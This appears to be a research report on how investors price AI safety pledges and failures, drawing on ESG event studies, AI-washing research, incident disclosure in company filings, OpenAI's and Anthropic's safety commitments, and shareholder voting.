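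On one point three of the studies agree. Good news is worth more when a company has done little good before:

- Flammer found smaller gains at companies that already had strong environmental records.
- Krüger found better reactions when the company had a history of controversies, so that the good news offset earlier harm.
- Bauer and colleagues found about twice the gain for a company's first pledge as for pledges in general.

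If investors treated AI companies the same way, a developer with a poor safety record would gain more from a safety pledge than a careful developer would, and each further pledge would bring a smaller gain.

### How the ESG and AI evidence compare

The AI column combines the results on failures and safety commitments from earlier sections.

| | ESG | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sample of bad news | 44,859 incidents | 120 failures |
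| Average reaction to bad news | −0.08% over three days in the largest sample; −0.65% to −0.88% in smaller, selected ones | A loss in the largest sample; smaller studies range from no consistent reaction to −21% |
| Largest sample of promises | 7,166 green pledges | No pooled study; four companies on one day in July 2023 |
| Average reaction to promises | +0.14% to +0.34% on the day | −0.7%, with a margin of about ±2 points |
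| Follow-through | Emissions 5% to 14% lower after five years | No common measure of risk to check against |

The last row shows the most important difference. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whichever company emits it, so researchers can compare a company with its competitors and its own past. The data are far from perfect because many companies do not report their emissions, so rating firms have to estimate them. Bauer and colleagues also left out emissions from suppliers and customers because those are hard to measure. Still, an investor who doubts a company's pledge can check its emissions figure every year.

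AI safety has no such unit. Researchers can count incidents, but a low count may mean that a company is careful, lucky or good at hiding its mistakes. Serious failures are also too rare for their number to be a reliable measure. Suppose a safety commitment halves a developer's yearly chance of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from the number of disasters, a researcher would need about 2,300 company-years of data with the commitment and as many without it. Test results are available sooner, but developers change both the models and the tests so often that scores from different years are hard to compare.

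If investors can't check whether a developer has kept its promise, they have less reason to bid up its shares. The stock gain from green pledges therefore probably overstates the gain from a similarly ambitious safety commitment.

Investors can also put a price on carbon emissions more easily than on AI safety. Governments already tax or limit emissions in many places, so a company that emits less can expect lower costs. An AI developer that prevents a disaster saves its shareholders only the part of the losses that the company itself would have borne.

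Studies of AI companies also have far fewer companies to compare. Bauer and colleagues could compare nearly a thousand pledging companies with thousands of others on the same days, which removes most of the effect of unrelated news. Only a handful of listed companies develop the most advanced AI models, and they compete directly. If one delays a model, its customers can often switch to a competitor the next day, and investors will include that loss in their reaction. A utility's customers usually can't switch to a dirtier competitor that quickly when it closes a coal plant.

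## Can investors tell real safety work from talk?

Some investors can tell substance from talk, but they seem to take months. The evidence comes from studies of companies that exaggerate their use of AI, because nobody seems to have tested safety promises in the same way. Safety work is probably harder to judge, since outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has kept its promises.

### When a promise reveals something

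In economics, a costly signal is an action that reveals a company's quality because a worse company would find it too expensive to copy. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on how job applicants use education to prove their ability.

Suppose investors can't tell which of two AI developers is careful and which is careless. If they knew, they would value the careful one at $110 billion and the careless one, which is likely to have expensive failures, at $90 billion. Because they don't know, they value each at $100 billion. Looking careful instead of careless is therefore worth $20 billion to either company.

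| Promise | Cost to the careful company | Cost to the careless company | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a list of safety principles | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | Both |
| Delay every release by six months | $25 billion | $25 billion | Neither |
| Release only models that pass an outside safety test | $2 billion | $25 billion | Only the careful company |

Only the third promise lets investors tell the two companies apart. The careless company's models would often fail the test, so keeping the promise would cost it more than the $20 billion it could gain. When the careful company makes the promise, its value rises from $100 billion to $108 billion. The careless company's value falls to $90 billion even though it has announced nothing, so an event study of the promise would miss that loss.

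The second promise fails as a signal because it costs both companies the same. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training by at least six weeks has a similar weakness. It suggests that the company's managers will give up some profit, but a fixed delay costs a careless lab about as much as a careful one.

So far the example assumes that companies keep their word. The careless company could also make the third promise and quietly break it. It gains $20 billion if nobody finds out. If somebody does, it loses that gain and perhaps another $30 billion in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. With a probability p of discovery, its expected gain in billions of dollars is

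20 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 20 − 50p

Lying is therefore profitable if the chance of discovery is below 40%. Even if discovery destroyed the company, lying would still be profitable if that chance were below 18%.

### Do investors see through exaggerated AI claims?

AI washing means overstating or misdescribing how a company uses or governs AI, or how good its AI is. Talking about AI can raise a share price. Allbirds said in 2026 that it would sell its shoe business and move into AI infrastructure, and its shares rose more than 580% in a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026).

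*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 American companies outside the technology industry said about AI on earnings calls with how many AI specialists they employed, judging from employees' CVs. Before 2019, a company that talked more about AI tended to go on to hire more specialists, but this has not been the case since.

Even so, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk went with a three-day cumulative abnormal return about 0.25 percentage points higher (t = 2.9). Li's text gives this as 0.25 basis points, but the other figures in the same table make sense only as percentages. The gain was about half as large for companies that employed no AI specialists over the following year, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

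Investors may have recognized empty talk later. Over 360 days, each additional standard deviation of talk was associated with 2.6 percentage points less return at companies without specialists than at others (t = −2.1). Without controls for size, profitability and other characteristics, the difference was 0.8 points and not statistically significant.

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) found a stronger version of the same pattern at about 2,300 Chinese companies. Exaggerated AI claims were associated with a gain of about 1.3 percentage points over seven days. Over 180 days, the return associated with these claims was 7.4 points lower at companies with little real investment (t = −5.3). What set off the reversal is unclear, because the methods section measures returns from the day the press or a regulator exposed the company, while the results table measures them from the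 earnings announcement. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper, also found that investors overvalue exaggerating companies for about three quarters.

Both Li and Wen and Guo judge whether a company's talk was empty by what it did over the following year. But a company may have meant what it said and then run short of money. Its shares would fall and it would hire nobody, so the data would look the same as if investors had caught it exaggerating.

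Professional investors' choices are better evidence that some investors can tell real work from talk. In Li's sample, companies that talked more about AI attracted slightly more AI-focused funds, but not if they had no AI staff. Wen and Guo found that long-term institutional investors in China reduced their holdings in companies that exaggerated, and they attribute this partly to site visits.

An investor could count a lab's safety researchers the way Li counted AI specialists. But those researchers also need computing power and influence over releases, and an investor can't learn from a CV whether they have either.

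Executives have a reason to exaggerate until investors notice. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than those whose chief executives had the least to gain, but the two groups barely differed in AI hiring.

### What does a discovered exaggeration cost?

There seems to be no pooled event study of share prices around AI-washing cases. Fortune (2024) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned investors in January 2024 about scams using AI buzzwords. The SEC's first AI-washing cases, that March, were against two investment advisers, which paid $400,000 in total. Neither had listed shares, so there was no share-price reaction to measure. The SEC's first such case against a publicly traded company, the restaurant-technology firm Presto Automation,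 ended in January 2025 without a fine.

Shareholders' lawsuits involve much larger sums. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a review by the consulting firm CRA, counts 87 American class actions over AI-related statements between 2021 and March 2026, of which 37 allege AI washing. The median company in the 87 cases had lost 58% of its peak market value by the end of the period in which it allegedly misled investors.

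That figure includes losses from market and industry movements, as CRA points out, so it is not the cost of being caught alone. It is also measured from the highest price in a period that typically lasts a year. A share with a daily standard deviation of 3% would typically end a year about 30% below its peak by chance alone. Lawyers also look for companies whose shares have fallen a long way, since larger losses mean larger claims.

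Individual cases have similar problems. The lending company Upstart lost 95% of its peak value, but rising interest rates were hurting lenders at the time. Shares in the data company Innodata fell 30% after a short seller, an investor who profits when a share falls, accused it in early 2024 of exaggerating its use of AI, according to Fortune (2026). If the fall took only a day or two, it was far larger than normal price movements, so the accusation probably cost shareholders something. But this is a single case, the figure isn't adjusted for market movements, and the fall became well known because it was large.

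Still, the Innodata case gives a rough idea of the incentives. A 1% chance of losing 30% would outweigh a typical gain of 0.25%. The 37 AI-washing suits amount to about seven a year. If a tenth of roughly 4,000 American listed companies exaggerated, each would face about a 2% chance of being sued each year. That might deter ordinary exaggeration if every suit caused as large a loss as the accusation against Innodata, but the chance is far below the 40% needed in the example of the two developers.

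These lawsuits also provide little evidence about safety promises. CRA sorts the allegations into eight categories, such as exaggerated capabilities, overstated demand and inadequate warnings about risk, and none specifically covers failure to do promised safety work.

### What company filings say about AI incidents

Annual reports should be more reliable than press releases. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) that false or incomplete statements in these reports can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. But companies have to disclose only financially material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

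In a November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues examined how well these filings cover AI incidents. They sorted incidents and the warnings in companies' filings into the same 24 types of risk. For each of 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Language models did most of the sorting and agreed closely with human checkers.

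| | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Company never disclosed the type of risk | 50% |
| System failures whose type of risk the company disclosed | 67% |
| Harms to society whose type of risk the company disclosed | 2% |
| Company revised its existing warning to reflect the incident | 1% |

System failures include errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems. Harms to society include disinformation, damage to news and information, and concentration of power. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to its search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

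Disclosure has improved quickly overall, but not for harms to society. The share of incidents whose type of risk was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, the share was still 96% from 2024 onwards.

Counting half of the incidents as covered is generous, because a general warning about the right type of risk is enough. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or failing AI systems, the relevant passages mention harm only to the company itself, not to victims.

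*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) applied a stricter test by searching company filings for mentions of the incident itself. It covered the year after each of 307 incidents at 21 American companies. The filings specifically mentioned only four incidents (1.3%, 95% interval 0.4% to 3.3%). Another three appeared only through a related legal case. The filings contained general warnings for 278 incidents, but covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved for only 84 of those.

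The incidents that companies specifically disclosed include Zillow's home-buying algorithm, which led to charges of about $304 million, and a Cruise accident that General Motors linked to a $478 million restructuring. Companies specifically mentioned none of the 57 incidents in which a generative AI system made an error. They disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents and four of the 215 least severe, but these numbers are too small to show whether severity affects disclosure.

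Both studies show that investors can't use filings to compare developers' safety records. Investors may still have known about the incidents, since all of them were already in a public database. The companies also may not have broken the law, because most of the incidents may have been financially unimportant.

We also can't determine from these studies what the undisclosed incidents cost, because Allmendinger and colleagues saw only what companies disclosed. An incident may be missing from the disclosures because it cost the company nothing, because the cost was small for a company of Alphabet's size, or because the company left out a cost it should have reported. Harms to society are nearly absent from the disclosures, which fits the first explanation, since people harmed by disinformation rarely have grounds to sue. To test this, researchers would have to link the incidents to fines, lawsuits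 and share prices.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic keep their promises?

OpenAI made an unusually specific promise in July 2023. It set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would devote to this problem, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. That amount was fixed, but AI companies' computing power grows quickly. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

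The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. That summer, OpenAI told US senators that its commitment was to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety across the company.

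The later version covers more computing power but is easier to meet, because routine work on existing products can count as safety. The original four-year period runs until July 2027, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has missed the total, but the company disbanded the team within the first year. Outsiders can't check either version without figures on how OpenAI uses its computing power.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped this commitment, which had applied regardless of what competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds public safety goals and regular reports on risk.

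Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said tests for dangerous capabilities had proved harder to interpret than expected and governments had been slow to act. These are serious arguments, but they also applied to the original promise. A pause was always going to put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage when competitors were close behind.

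Anthropic changed its promise openly, so investors could at least see the change. But if a company can withdraw a promise once it becomes expensive to keep, a careless company can make the same promise. The revision doesn't mean Anthropic now does less safety work, since nine months later it delayed training though no rule required it to.

Neither company was publicly traded when these events happened, so there was no share price from which to measure the financial effect. A study that measured only the market's reaction on the day of a promise would also be incomplete, because investors in 2023 could not have known that OpenAI would dissolve the team or that Anthropic would rewrite its policy.

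### Would audits or incident reports make promises checkable?

An audit would help if it made discovery likely enough. In the example of the two developers, an auditor with a 50% chance of catching a broken promise would turn the careless company's expected gain from lying into an expected loss of $5 billion. If the company could choose a lenient auditor with only a 20% chance of catching it, lying would still gain it an expected $10 billion. The auditor's independence therefore matters as much as the audit requirement. Six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but it is too early to judge how strict those audits will be.

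Allmendinger and colleagues cite one encouraging precedent. After a published independent audit found that several companies' AI systems worked better for some groups of people than others, the companies narrowed the gaps. The audit measured the systems themselves, so the companies could not improve their results with a better policy document.

Under reporting rules, companies would instead have to tell investors about failures. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending to AI the SEC's requirement that companies report material cyberattacks. The SEC would define material AI incidents, with examples such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require compensating many customers.

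The rule would give researchers clearer event dates, but its materiality test would still leave out harm that costs the company little. The rule also wouldn't cover private developers such as OpenAI.

Disclosure rules can make companies' risk warnings less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that, before the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. This link weakened after the guidance because companies began to disclose the risks whether or not they were especially exposed.

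A separate incident-reporting system could cover harm to anyone. The Future Society, a nonprofit, has called for a national database of AI incidents, like those for aviation and medical devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). It also matters whether the reports are published. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so investors may never see the reports.

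Serious incidents are too rare to show which developer is careful. Near misses, in which an AI system could have caused harm but didn't, are more useful because there are more of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes them in its definition of an incident. If a careless company averaged 20 near misses a year and a careful one 10, a single year's count would identify the careless company about nine times in ten. But this works only if both companies look equally hard for near misses and report them honestly. If investors punished high counts, companies would have a reason to stop looking, so regulators might learn more by keeping individual reports confidential.

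Anthropic's stock-market listing provides another partial check, because the company can now be held liable for misleading statements in its filings. American law protects many statements about future plans if they come with adequate warnings, so the check is stronger for claims about past actions. A statement that the company used 20% of its computing power for alignment work last year would be easier to enforce than a promise to do so over the next four years. An auditor could check the statement against the company's records of computer use, although those records would not show whether the research had made the models any safer.

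## Does investor pressure change what companies do?

A fall in a company's share price can make AI systems safer only if managers respond, because the fall doesn't directly reduce the company's cash. Managers might respond because they learn something from the price, lose some of their own pay, or find that new capital costs more. Investors can also press them directly, through votes and private meetings. Hardly anyone has tested these effects on AI safety, so the best evidence comes from studies of ordinary AI investment and climate.

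### Do managers learn from the share price?

Managers know their own company better than outsiders do, but investors may collectively know more about whether a new technology will be profitable. Cao, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback on Emerging Corporate Policies*, tested whether managers use that knowledge. They collected 41,263 statements from 2010 to 2019 in which American companies mentioned plans to invest in AI on earnings calls or in regulatory filings. They compared the five-day cumulative abnormal return (CAR) for each statement with the change in the number of AI jobs the company advertised from the year before the statement to the year after.

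Companies advertised more AI jobs after a better stock-market reaction. In the headline result, a CAR one standard deviation (9.3 percentage points) higher went with about 0.8% more AI job postings, which matches the test without control variables. Controlling for size, profitability, overall hiring and other differences between companies lowers the coefficient from 0.087 to 0.053 (t = 3.3), which implies an effect of about 0.5% (0.053 × 9.3%). AI postings grew by 8.8% on average, so a CAR 9.3 percentage points lower would reduce expected growth only to about 8.3%.

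The same news could also have moved both the share price and the hiring. Cao and colleagues think it is more likely that companies learned from the share price reaction, because prices fell after nearly half of the statements even though almost all of them announced an expansion. If investors had just welcomed the growth they expected, prices should have risen. The link between the price reaction and later hiring was also stronger after falls than after rises, although that difference is significant only at the 10% level.

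This argument doesn't rule out bad news elsewhere in the same earnings call, which could lower the share price and later lead the company to hire fewer people. Two stricter tests address this problem. One uses only the price change during the hour in which managers discussed their AI plans (t = 2.0), and the other uses only filings about a single subject (t = 1.8). Both results point the same way, but their statistical significance is borderline. The lack of a similar response when companies announced conventional technology, or mentioned AI without an investment plan, also supports the case for learning.

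In a discussion of *Feedback on Emerging Corporate Policies*, Morck (2024) objected that the direction of causation is hard to establish, because investors try to predict what managers will do while managers watch investors. He also pointed out that the significance tests allow for correlation within each company but not within each year, which could make the t-statistics too large, and that the regressions give every CAR the same weight, although some are mostly noise. That last problem would usually make a real effect look smaller. In the latest version, *Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies* (2026), Cao and colleagues still consider learning the more likely explanation.

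Even if they are right, managers in this study learned what investors thought about profits. A manager who learned about safety in the same way would spend less on it whenever investors thought it a waste of money. Investors' reactions to one company may not change what other companies do, either. Competitors changed their green hiring after seeing how investors reacted to another company's green plans, but they did not do the same for AI. Jie He suggests in *How Do Corporate Managers Invest in AI and Green Technologies* that companies view AI investments as specific to each firm. If they view AI failures that way too, a penalty for one developer would do little to change how the others behave.

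### Executives' own pay

Executives who own a lot of their company's shares have a personal reason to avoid a fall in the price. In *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) used American mutual funds' holdings and votes to compare investors who threaten to sell with investors who try to persuade. Threats to sell improved companies' social behaviour mainly where the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price.

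Executives' incentives also depend on the form of their pay. Suppose a share trades at $100, and releasing an AI system early would move it to either $120 or $70 with equal probability. The average outcome is $95, so shareholders should prefer to wait. But an executive with options to buy the share at $100 gains $20 in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one. If the options are about to expire, the executive does better by releasing early. Kamiya and colleagues found that some boards replaced options with restricted shares after data breaches, which removed a reason to take such risks.

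Pay that depends on the share price can also discourage precautions. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier) uses a theoretical model to show that disclosing more about a company's social performance can backfire. The share price then reflects the cost of reform more fully, so managers who care about the price are less willing to reform. An AI developer's chief executive would likewise be less willing to accept a long safety delay if investors could see exactly what it cost and most of the benefit went to people who own no shares.

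### Does selling shares make capital more expensive?

When an investor sells a share, another investor buys it, and the company neither gains nor loses money. But if enough investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the price has to fall until others are willing to buy more. Those buyers then earn a higher return on what they paid, so the company's cost of capital rises and some of its projects are no longer worth doing.

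Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how large this effect is. It depends on how much money the boycotting investors have, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. In a simple version of such a model, where both groups of shares are equally volatile, the increase in the required return is roughly

m × d × (1 − ρ²) × s ÷ (1 − s)

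Here m is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, d is the avoided companies' share of the market, ρ is the correlation between the avoided companies' returns and those of other companies, and s is the boycotters' share of all invested wealth. If ρ is close to 1, the avoided shares are good substitutes for the others, so other investors will hold more of them for little extra return.

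Berk and van Binsbergen put s at just under 2% in the United States and d at about a quarter. If m is 6% and ρ is 0.93, the formula gives an increase of about 0.004 percentage points, close to their own estimate of 0.0044 points (0.44 basis points). At their estimate, a company considering a $1 billion project would need to earn an extra $44,000 a year from it, which would hardly ever change the decision. They estimate that boycotters would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a substantial effect. At 80%, the formula gives an increase of about 0.8 points.

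One study found that joining or leaving the FTSE USA 4 Good index, which the largest social index fund tracks, had little effect on a company's share price or cost of capital.

Replacing the 2% in the formula with a higher estimate of 6% raises the result only to about 0.013 points. The 6% comes from *Green tilts* (2025), which estimates that investment institutions shifted about that share of their assets for environmental, social and governance reasons between 2012 and 2023. The study also found that households and smaller institutions increasingly favoured polluting companies, which offsets some of the pressure.

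Companies' own beliefs pose a more serious challenge. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2025) collected companies' estimates of their own cost of capital. Since 2016, green companies' estimates have been about 1 percentage point lower than polluting companies', a gap more than 200 times as large as Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Managers use these estimates when they choose projects, so the gap could affect investment even if the estimates are wrong. Some energy companies also applied a lower rate to their green divisions than to the rest of the business.

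However, the gap appeared when both governments and investors were becoming more concerned about the climate, so some of it may reflect the risk of regulation, which would exist even without a boycott. In slides on the same research, Gormsen, Huber and Oh report that 21% of academics asked thought green companies had a lower cost of capital, 23% thought they did not, and 55% were unsure.

The cost of capital may matter more for AI than it did when technology companies paid for most of their growth from profits. In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Makinde and Lee cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that companies will spend nearly $3 trillion on data centres by 2028 and will have to borrow about half of it. An extra percentage point of interest on $1.5 trillion would cost $15 billion a year, while an extra 0.44 basis points would cost $66 million. But the extra cost would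 encourage care only if lenders charged careless developers more than careful ones.

### Can expensive capital make a company behave worse?

If investors did raise a company's cost of capital, the company might cut the safety spending they wanted. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on safety research now to avoid a $150 million loss in eight years. At a required return of 5%, avoiding that loss is worth 150 ÷ 1.05⁸, or about $102 million today, so the research is worth doing. At 6%, it is worth only about $94 million, so the company would do better to skip the research.

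Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found evidence of this effect in pollution. They sorted companies by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue and examined how emissions changed after each company's cost of capital changed. In the most polluting fifth, a 1 percentage point increase in the cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales, according to The Evidence-Based Investor, a financial website. With other measures of the cost of capital, the increase was four to five tonnes. The cleanest companies showed no significant response.

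A company might also pollute more because its business is doing badly, regardless of its cost of capital. To address this, Hartzmark and Shue tested the returns of other companies in its industry. They also compared companies with more and less debt, and used changes in investors' demand for dividends, which raise some companies' share prices for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. The results of all three tests were in the same direction.

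The effect is modest, though. The most polluting companies emitted about 1,300 tonnes per million dollars of revenue on average, so 6.2 tonnes is an increase of about 0.5%. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that boycotts raise the cost of capital by only 0.0044 points, the increase is 0.03 tonnes. Boycotts would then do almost no harm or good, because they barely change the cost of capital.

Hartzmark and Shue take no position on how far boycotts have changed the cost of capital, and they accept that the overall effect may not be counterproductive. A company that can't raise money cheaply may shrink, and its total emissions may fall even if it pollutes more per dollar. The prospect of cheaper capital could also encourage polluters to reform. But Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds offered little such encouragement because the funds rewarded percentage cuts in emissions. Travelers,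 an insurance company, emits about one tonne per million dollars of revenue, and the building-materials company Martin Marietta emits about 1,000. If Travelers eliminated its emissions, the saving per dollar of revenue would equal a 0.1% cut at Martin Marietta.

Edmans and colleagues' model supports part of this criticism. A company has no reason to reform if investors will exclude it whatever it does. Investors could promise to invest if it reforms, but their money would then help it expand and do more harm in total. Similarly, a fund could reward an AI developer's safety work by investing in it, and thereby pay for a more dangerous model.

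### Is it better to sell or to vote?

In theory, investors who care about harm to others should usually keep their shares and vote rather than sell. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a model in which some investors give at least a little weight to other people's welfare. Selling lowers the share price, which attracts investors who don't care about the harm, so if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies become clean.

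Voting avoids this problem because a small shareholder bears very little of the cost. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of harm to other people, a net benefit to society of $2 billion. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000. If their vote decided the matter, they would have reason to support the measure as long as they valued a dollar of benefit to society at more than one two-millionth of a dollar of their own. A founder who owns 13% would lose $130 million, and would have to value a dollar of benefit to society at more than 6.5 cents of their own.

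In the model, voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly responsible. If most are entirely selfish, selling works better, but neither strategy generally produces the best outcome. Voters also need to know which measures are worth their cost. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that specialised funds could do this research and vote on their clients' behalf. That would be harder for AI safety than for pollution, because even experts disagree about which precautions work.

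Real votes are also weaker than those in the model. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority vote. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2025) studied an unexpected 2021 SEC decision to allow more climate proposals. Shares in companies with high emissions fell when the SEC announced the decision, but the researchers found no evidence that these companies cut their emissions afterwards. Investors apparently expected the proposals to lower the companies' value without producing the benefit that supporters wanted.

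Saint-Jean, however, found that persuasion generally works, particularly when directors risk losing their seats at re-election. In 2021 a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil despite owning only about 0.02% of the company's shares, because large investment funds voted for its candidates.

Private talks can also have some effect. Globalance's *Results of the latest research* summarises a 2024 study by Heeb and Kölbel, in which companies were more likely to adopt science-based climate targets after financial institutions pressed them to. The effect was stronger when the investors also credibly threatened to sell. However, adopting a target is much easier than meeting it, and Globalance is an investment manager with an interest in showing that such pressure works.

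### Shareholder votes on AI

Makinde and Lee report that shareholders in the United States and Canada filed about 55 proposals on AI in 2024 and 2025. Both work for SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that organises investor campaigns and filed the 2025 Alphabet proposal below. "Independent votes" excludes votes by company insiders.

| Company and year | What the proposal requested | Support |
|---|---|---|
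| Meta, 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 53.6% of independent votes |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 45.7% of independent votes |
| Netflix, 2024 | Report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | 43.3% |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% |
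| Amazon, 2025 | Report on meeting climate goals while expanding data centres | 20% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Human-rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% (37.7% of independent votes) |

None of these proposals passed. At Meta, most independent votes were in favour, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of all votes through shares with extra voting rights. Alphabet's founders also hold such shares. If every insider opposed the 2025 proposal, independent shareholders cast 14.3 ÷ 37.7, or 38%, of the votes, so it would have failed even if all of them had supported it.

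Founder control therefore removes the main advantage of voting in Broccardo and colleagues' model, because the small shareholders who would lose least from a precaution can't outvote the founder, who would lose most. It also weakens the threat that Saint-Jean found effective, because directors needn't fear losing an election that the founder decides. At Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Netflix, which have no controlling founder, the proposals failed because most votes went against them.

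A shareholder proposal can have an effect without passing. In 2024, the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, withdrew its requests for AI transparency reports at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with both companies. These are the clearest examples of companies giving shareholders something in return for withdrawing a proposal, but agreeing to publish information doesn't show that either company changed how it uses AI. The vote shares at other companies don't show such a change either. To find out, researchers would need to compare what companies did after high and low votes with what similar companies did without a proposal.

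The requests were also modest. Makinde and Lee group the proposals into four main themes: human rights, misinformation, disclosure and the environment. In all seven proposals in the table, investors asked for a report or an assessment. They did not ask any company to delay a model, spend more on alignment work or accept an outside limit on what it could release. A company could have agreed to every request without changing its safety budget.

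### Investors in private labs

Investors in a private lab can't put a proposal to a public shareholder meeting, but they have power because they supply new money. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that responsible investors can achieve the most by funding worthwhile projects that ordinary investors would reject. Refusing to fund a profitable project achieves much less, since someone else will usually fund it.

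An early attempt to buy influence over safety came from a donor. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, saying it hoped to influence the lab's approach to safety and governance. The foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without the grant. The same sum would buy far less influence today, when single investors put tens of billions of dollars into the company.

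Investors' power became more visible in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The board controlled the company through a non-profit and had no legal duty to put investors' profits first. Investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital still pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. After Altman returned, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

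This case shows that formal independence may do little to protect a board if the company's money and staff can go elsewhere. A board that stopped a release on safety grounds could face the same pressure. But the case does not show that investors opposed a safety measure, since the later review found that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. We also cannot separate the investors' influence from that of the employees, many of whom expected to sell shares in a deal that Thrive was leading.

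In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could reduce it to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. The restructuring gave investors ordinary shares, replacing a system that limited their profits. OpenAI completed it that October, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge it. The safety conditions came from these officials, who secured, among other things, a commitment that a safety committee of the non-profit's board would keep the authority to stop a model's release.

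## Is the penalty large enough to pay for alignment work?

If each AI failure permanently cost a company about 1% of its value, avoiding that loss could justify a good deal of spending on alignment work at the largest companies. The lasting loss may well be smaller. Even a 1% loss would give shareholders too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

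### What prevention is worth to shareholders

Suppose a safety programme lowers the yearly chance of an incident by d, and an incident permanently costs a company a share c of its value V. Shareholders then gain, on average,

d × c × V

a year. For a company worth $3 trillion, a 1% loss is $30 billion. If the programme lowers the yearly chance of an incident from 20% to 10%, the expected gain is 10% × $30 billion, or $3 billion a year. The programme pays for itself if it costs less than that.

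| Case | Company value (V) | Lasting loss (c) | Fall in yearly chance (d) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3 trillion | 1% | 10 points | $3 billion |
| Smaller loss | $3 trillion | 0.1% | 10 points | $300 million |
| Rarer incident | $3 trillion | 1% | 1 point | $300 million |
| Loss that reverses | $3 trillion | 0% | 10 points | Almost nothing |
| Small company | $5 billion | 1% | 10 points | $5 million |
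| Small company, larger loss | $5 billion | 5% | 10 points | $25 million |

If the share price recovers completely, shareholders who keep their shares lose money only if the company issues new shares while the price is low. Those who sell before the recovery also lose. Raising $10 billion while the price is 1% too low costs existing shareholders about $100 million. An alignment programme that cuts the annual chance of that loss by 10 percentage points is therefore worth about $10 million a year to them.

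The small company pays about as much for a skilled engineer as a large one does, but it has far less value to protect. At $500,000 each, $5 million pays for ten engineers. Small companies seem to lose a larger percentage of their value after a failure, but even a 5% loss justifies spending only $25 million a year.

There is too little evidence on AI failures to say which value of c is right. If c is 0.30%, the average loss in the larger breach sample, the $3 trillion company would gain $900 million a year. The 95% interval for that average, 0.04% to 0.57%, gives a range of $120 million to $1.7 billion a year. The breach losses were measured over three days, and nobody has shown that they last.

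There is even less evidence about d. A company can count its incidents before and after it starts a programme, but its products and number of users change at the same time.

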